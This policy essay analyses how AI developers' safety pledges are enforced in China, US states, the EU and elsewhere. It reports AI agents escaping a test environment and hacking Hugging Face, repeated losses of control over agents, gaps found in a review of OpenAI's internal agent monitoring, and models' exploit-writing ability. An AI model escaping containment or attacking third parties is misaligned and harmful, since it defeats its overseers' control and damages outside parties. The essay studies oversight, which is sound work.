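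Foreign governments have supplied some of the missing information. In July 2026, the US and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Moonshot had published the model's weights, so the testers did not need the company's permission. CAISI, the US institute, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack or trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

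Moonshot's Chinese app may have stronger safeguards than the version the institutes tested. But the published pass marks would not have required Moonshot to measure K3's hacking ability or reveal it.

### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot was not among the alliance's first signatories, but in October 2026 it took a more specific step than any of the six commitments required. Its engineers had noticed that Kimi models became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, without being deliberately trained to. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, they removed security-related material from the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

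Moonshot then compared the model with a version that had kept the material. Both were given three attempts per task to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0% (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still substantially better at these tasks than Kimi K3, which means the filtering removed only part of the gain from further training.

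Maier called the comparison rare and worth having, but more modest than Moonshot's framing suggested. Moonshot published the weights in early November, so outsiders can now measure how well the released model hacks, but they can't check how much the filtering achieved without the unfiltered version. Anyone with enough computing power could also train the missing skills back into the model. Baptista (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that a developer has little control over weights once they are widely available.

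Moonshot also said that in future releases it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been on the market for at least three months. This principle sets no fixed limit, because if OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release one too. OpenAI's own framework similarly lets it relax its requirements when a rival takes more risk.

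It is unclear whether the state made Moonshot filter the data. A week before Moonshot announced the model, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The proposal probably came too late to cause the filtering, which Moonshot must have done well before the announcement, but the company could have heard about the proposal early or guessed what officials wanted. It also had commercial reasons to filter, because foreign customers may avoid a model with a reputation for helping hackers. Moonshot did not have to choose between safety and a large loss, so its decision shows little about whether it would keep its principle if that meant losing a lot of money.

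### Two kinds of promise

Chinese firms' promises about content and about catastrophic risk differ on all four of the questions used for earlier cases:

| | Political content | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could see a breach | Officials, rivals and ordinary users | The developer, and outside testers if it publishes the weights |
| Who could punish it | The CAC | Several agencies, with few specific rules so far |
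| Who could waive the punishment | The CAC and the Party's leaders | The same agencies and leaders |
| What the state wanted | No challenge to the Party | Growth and influence abroad, with growing concern about misuse |

The lock-in hypothesis fits the first kind well because a forbidden answer is easy to find, the regulator cares about it, and a firm could lose its right to operate. The CAC has also punished apps from large companies. In 2026 it penalised ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). But enforcement may depend on political campaigns, and Concordia AI's 2025 report called it "selective and uneven" (quoted in *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*).

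But controls on content are legal duties, so their survival shows that the state enforces its own rules. It is only indirect evidence that close ties to the state make a voluntary pledge last. The alliance's commitments are a better test, but they are worded so loosely that a breach would be hard to prove. For instance, a signatory that publishes a model with weak safeguards can say that it considered them "appropriate".

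A severe punishment does little to make a firm keep its promises if officials rarely look for breaches or rarely care about them. Suppose keeping a promise costs a firm 100 and losing its licence would cost it 2,000. If the promise is about political content, with a 90% chance that officials detect a breach and a 10% chance that they waive the penalty, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,620. If it is about catastrophic risk, with a 20% chance of detection and an 80% chance of a waiver, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 80. The threat of losing the licence therefore gives the firm a strong reason to keep the first promise but too little reason to keep the second, because the expected penalty is less than the 100 it would save by breaking it.

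The government's interest in growth gives it a reason to grant waivers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that officials did not treat the open release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing city government advertised it as the world's largest open-source model (*Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026). These examples are weaker evidence for the release hypothesis than the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, because no public record shows Chinese officials asking a developer to drop a safety promise. A private request might never become public, since Chinese journalists and courts have little freedom to expose one.

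The agencies may also be unable to enforce promises about catastrophic risk even if they want to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes authority over AI as scattered among many Chinese ministries and security bodies, and says that those with power lack the specialised skill to evaluate frontier models. The CAC's years of practice at judging political speech are of little use for judging whether a model could design a pathogen.

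### Is Beijing becoming more serious about catastrophic risk?

There is a good case that these commitments are more than signals. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called for AI to stay secure and controllable. The conference chair's statement (CCTV News, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明*, 2026) urged the leading AI companies to add necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. In September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had warned about loss of control and about the use of AI in biology, and that a new version of the national AI safety framework had come out. Its briefs that autumn also covered Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

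Chinese firms have good reason to respond to such warnings before any law requires it, because a start-up that ignores one of Xi's concerns may later need a permit from officials who remember that it did. On this view, Moonshot's filtering, the export proposal and the alliance's commitments are part of one process, in which the state announces a concern, firms adjust, and regulators then turn what the better firms already do into rules.

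Equally recent evidence supports the sceptics. CAICT's November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT thought it unlikely to happen soon. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the safety benchmark a state-led group began building in July 2026 addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories still treated safety mainly as a matter of compliance. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* raised the possibility that the export controls may be meant to keep valuable technology in China as much as to prevent attacks. The chair's statement that called for guardrails also encouraged open-source development and respect for companies' own choices about it.

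On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of a model. Developers would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose risks, incidents and flaws, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", where firms can experiment under lighter rules.

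A disclosure law would make the alliance's promise of transparency much harder to abandon, but the law's value to outsiders would depend on who receives the reports. If developers reported only to officials, the CAC would learn more about dangerous models, but the public would still have to rely on foreign testers. Those testers can examine a Chinese model without permission only while its developer keeps publishing the weights.

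## Which outside checks still work

American developers face more people who could act without the national government's permission than Chinese developers do. These include state prosecutors, European regulators, employees and shareholders. How useful each is depends on whether they can see a breach and punish it, and whether the firm or its government partner can stop them.

### California's law and the attack it missed

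California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a firm's safety plan legally binding. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Such a firm must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. It may not make materially false statements about those risks or about whether it is following the plan. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

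Under SB 53, a firm writes its own safety plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. The law does make it riskier for a firm to break its plan in secret.

That same month the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for hacking but hadn't added the safeguards its plan required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the plan's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, complained that SB 53 basically requires a firm to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice"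 and be honest about it, Fortune reported. The honesty requirement is still worth having, even if a firm can keep its plan vague.

A more serious test came in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Firms generally have to report an incident only if someone has died or been hurt, a catastrophe has begun, or a model has deceived its developer in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

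*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened California's law after lobbying by technology companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the basic approach of letting firms design their own safety practices while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. But it concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's contributors has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. So few people understand these systems that the state and the firms recruit from the same small group.

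### Older laws with a wider reach

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control but did not follow its own policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI will have to pay for breaking a safety promise that no AI law required it to make.

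Bonta says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The victim, Hugging Face, detected it before any regulator did, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering his subpoenas largely with public material.

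No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

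The unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

California has its own reasons to be lenient, since it taxes the AI industry. When Attorney General Bonta's office negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, it obtained safety concessions and a promise that the company would stay in the state (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later.

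Other states can act even if California does not. Alabama's Republican attorney general issued a subpoena over the attack in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and a coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida sued in June, alleging that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). At least eight states were already suing over harm to children and dangerous advice from the chatbot. Having many states involved resembles Schelling's advice to bet with many people, because OpenAI would have to settle with each state separately.

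### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives firms 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $30 million and barred firms from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both provisions away. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

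The European Union can impose far larger fines. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

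The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December it had held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to say how willingly it will use them.

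Suppose a firm with $20 billion in revenue could save $100 million by skipping a safety test its plan requires. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. Under the European rules, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A 20% chance of paying that would deter the firm, because the average cost of $120 million is more than it would save.

The European rules have gaps too. They cover models that a firm offers in the EU, so it is unclear how far they apply to an experimental model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could not enforce a pledge like Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models.

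The US government can discourage Europe from enforcing its laws, though it can't repeal them. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. The proposal shows that the Commission can delay rules before it has fined anyone, but it does not prove that the threats worked, because many European companies had also wanted a delay.

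### Attempts to override state law

State AI laws are not fully independent of Washington, because Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then tried to limit state laws by executive order. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to block it.

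In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

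Supporters of a single federal rule reasonably argue that a firm that must follow fifty different laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety, and that a state may lack the experts to judge a frontier model. But the bargain would also have weakened the states, the enforcers least dependent on the White House, and relied more on a federal government that buys from these firms and wants them to beat China.

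Obernolte and Trahan then led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. According to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), Senate negotiators worked in September on a draft that would have given firms a legal duty of care, allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

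### The bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won the November elections and take control of Congress in January 2027. By early December three stronger bills were competing, none of which would override stricter state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
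| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Firms would need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the firms | Firms would have to meet federal standards and might have to limit how fast their models improve |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others, so a company like Hugging Face could seek compensation without waiting for an official to act. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

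All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose officials could decline to block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would protect against that better than the Act's evaluators would, because courts would apply the rule.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive bill in 2026, but Barmann noted that Congress had still not passed it.

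### Evaluators who need an invitation

Private evaluators can examine things that no law yet lets a state inspect. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review of how OpenAI monitors the AI agents its own staff use. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had deep access to the monitoring system and tested it for three weeks. They tested the system as it was on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack.

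The researchers found gaps in the monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended it to more of its training and testing. OpenAI gave critics access and let the public read the result, which a firm that only wanted praise would probably not have done. The review went well beyond the usual test of a finished model and was closer to INPO's visits to nuclear plants.

INPO returns to a plant every couple of years whether or not the managers liked its last report, and a utility that leaves INPO loses its insurance. METR, by contrast, can return only if OpenAI agrees, and its only way to punish the company is to publish its findings. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its criticism. METR did publish unwelcome findings in this case, but outsiders cannot know what a less confident evaluator would leave out.

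The public would learn more from a firm's refusal to allow an outside review if reviews were regular. If a firm promised yearly reviews by a named evaluator, people would notice a missing one, but they can infer little from a missing review when none was due.

### Employees and the limits of their protection

Employees see more than any evaluator and are hard to replace. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. They acted to restore a chief executive, not to defend a safety promise, but few regulators could have moved the company as quickly.

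On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing was fairly safe because so many people did it and the letter accused no particular firm of a breach. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though the summer's accidents may have influenced him more than the letter did.

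Reporting one's own employer is much riskier. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said that an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

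The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets such as model weights, even from people with good intentions, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders cannot judge who was right without the investigation's evidence. Even if the punishment was fair, it may make the company's other employees less willing to answer METR's questions frankly, as METR needs them to do. They now know that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved talking to METR.

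SB 53 would probably not protect an employee in that position. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the firm who can deal with the problem, but not to a private evaluator or a journalist. It also protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who found a falsified test would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary pledge is often legal.

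Firms can also use money to keep employees silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company released former staff from these terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Even a protected employee needs someone independent to report to. In Japan, officials gave TEPCO the identity of an inspector who had reported the company to them.

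### When a false safety claim defrauds investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, which will give investors a way to challenge its safety claims in court. A company selling shares must describe its business and risks in a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if that document made a false statement about something important or misled them by leaving out a fact. They usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the false statement.

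A claim such as "we monitor all our internal AI agents" would create liability if the company monitored only half of them and a reasonable investor would have cared. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to sue over. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a company can be liable for an opinion such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate" if it did not hold that opinion, or if it left out facts that undermined the basis for it, such as a warning from its own engineers.

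Damages compensate investors only for their own losses, not for harm to the public. If someone buys 1,000 shares at $100 each and they fall to $70 after the false claim about monitoring comes to light, the starting figure for damages is $30 a share. If the company proves that a general fall in AI stocks caused $20 of the drop, the investor recovers $10 a share, or $10,000. If the share price never falls, the investor recovers nothing, however dangerous the unmonitored agents were.

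Securities law also punishes lies more readily than changes of mind. Liability under Section 11 depends on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect. If a company sincerely promised to pause dangerous training, warned investors that it might revise the policy, and revised it a year later, it would probably owe them nothing.

The cases against Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes show that this check can work on a firm the government depends on. In 2021, shareholders who accused the directors of neglecting safety won a $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid to the company. Prosecutors had no power to drop that case. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Both sums were small compared with the cost of the grounding.

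Anthropic's employees would also have more protection if the company listed its shares. Federal law forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An employee who knew that a safety claim in the filing was false would have a reason to report it even if SB 53 did not apply.

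Shareholders will be able to sue Anthropic, but they will have almost no say in running it. Fortune reported in October that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold its stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. They would keep that control until the number of founders in the holding company had been below three for 90 days. If every other shareholder opposed dropping a safety policy, the founders could still outvote them.

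The trust structure may protect safety pledges from shareholders who want faster growth. It could also protect executives who abandon a pledge. The trustees could replace directors who abandon one, but the company can amend the trust's powers, and no outside investor can force the trustees to act.

The government could weaken shareholders' suits without changing the Securities Act. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up share offerings by companies that require investors to resolve such claims in private arbitration. Arbitration would make it harder for investors to bring claims together and would keep much of the evidence out of public view.

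### Federal watchdogs, reporters and other governments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act on deceptive safety claims, but the president can dismiss its commissioners, and its chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, after the White House told it to reconsider orders that burdened AI. Critics said the original case was weak because the tool also had honest uses, so the reversal might have been right. It still shows that a new administration can cancel an earlier one's order.

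Congress can compel testimony, including from the officials who deal with AI firms. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about claims that a customer had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had not known about this. Senators also planned to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Hashim and colleagues expect many more subpoenas once Democrats take over. A committee can reveal facts that let a state or a shareholder sue, though it cannot fine a company itself.

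Inspectors general examine government agencies, so they are well placed to discover whether officials quietly excused a breach, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general did in the case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Reporters exposed the NSA's warrantless surveillance and OpenAI's exit agreements, but they need sources. Neither reporters nor Britain's AI Security Institute can impose penalties.

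### How the checks compare

| Check | Can it see a breach? | Can it punish one? | Who could switch it off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Partly, through firms' own reports | Yes, with small fines | Congress; a firm can also rewrite its plan |
| State suits over deception or nuisance | Yes, by subpoena, once someone raises the alarm | Yes, through a court | Congress, in part; each state can drop its own case |
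| EU rules | Yes, with a right to test models | Yes, up to 3% of revenue | The EU itself, perhaps under US pressure |
| Private evaluators | Yes, while they have access | Only through publicity | The firm |
| Employees | Yes, often first | By leaving or speaking out | The firm, through dismissal or secrecy agreements |
| Shareholders' suits | After a disclosure | Yes, if investors lost money | Congress; arbitration terms can weaken them |
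| FTC | Yes, by investigation | Yes | The White House |
| Congress | Yes, by subpoena | Mainly through publicity and new laws | Its own majority |
| Inspectors general | Yes, inside agencies | No | The White House |
| The press | If a source talks | Only through publicity | Nobody directly, but sources can go silent |
| British testing | Yes, with the firm's consent for unreleased models | Only through publicity | The firm or the British government |

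Several of these checks would probably fail at the same time. If three checks each had an even chance of missing a breach, independently of one another, all three would miss it one time in eight. But if a reporter, a state prosecutor and a shareholder's lawyer all relied on the same employee, and that employee had an even chance of staying silent, all three would miss it half the time. Dismissals that frighten staff can therefore weaken checks that seem separate. A determined White House could also disable several other checks at once, since it can dismiss FTC commissioners and inspectors general, and a friendly Congress could override the states' AI laws in a single vote. Military work is the worst case, because secrecy keeps evidence from the press and the courts, the EU's rules do not apply, and Congress may cancel liability afterwards, as it did for the telephone companies. European regulators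 and shareholders are the least likely to fail along with the rest, but only when the breach is in a firm's commercial business.
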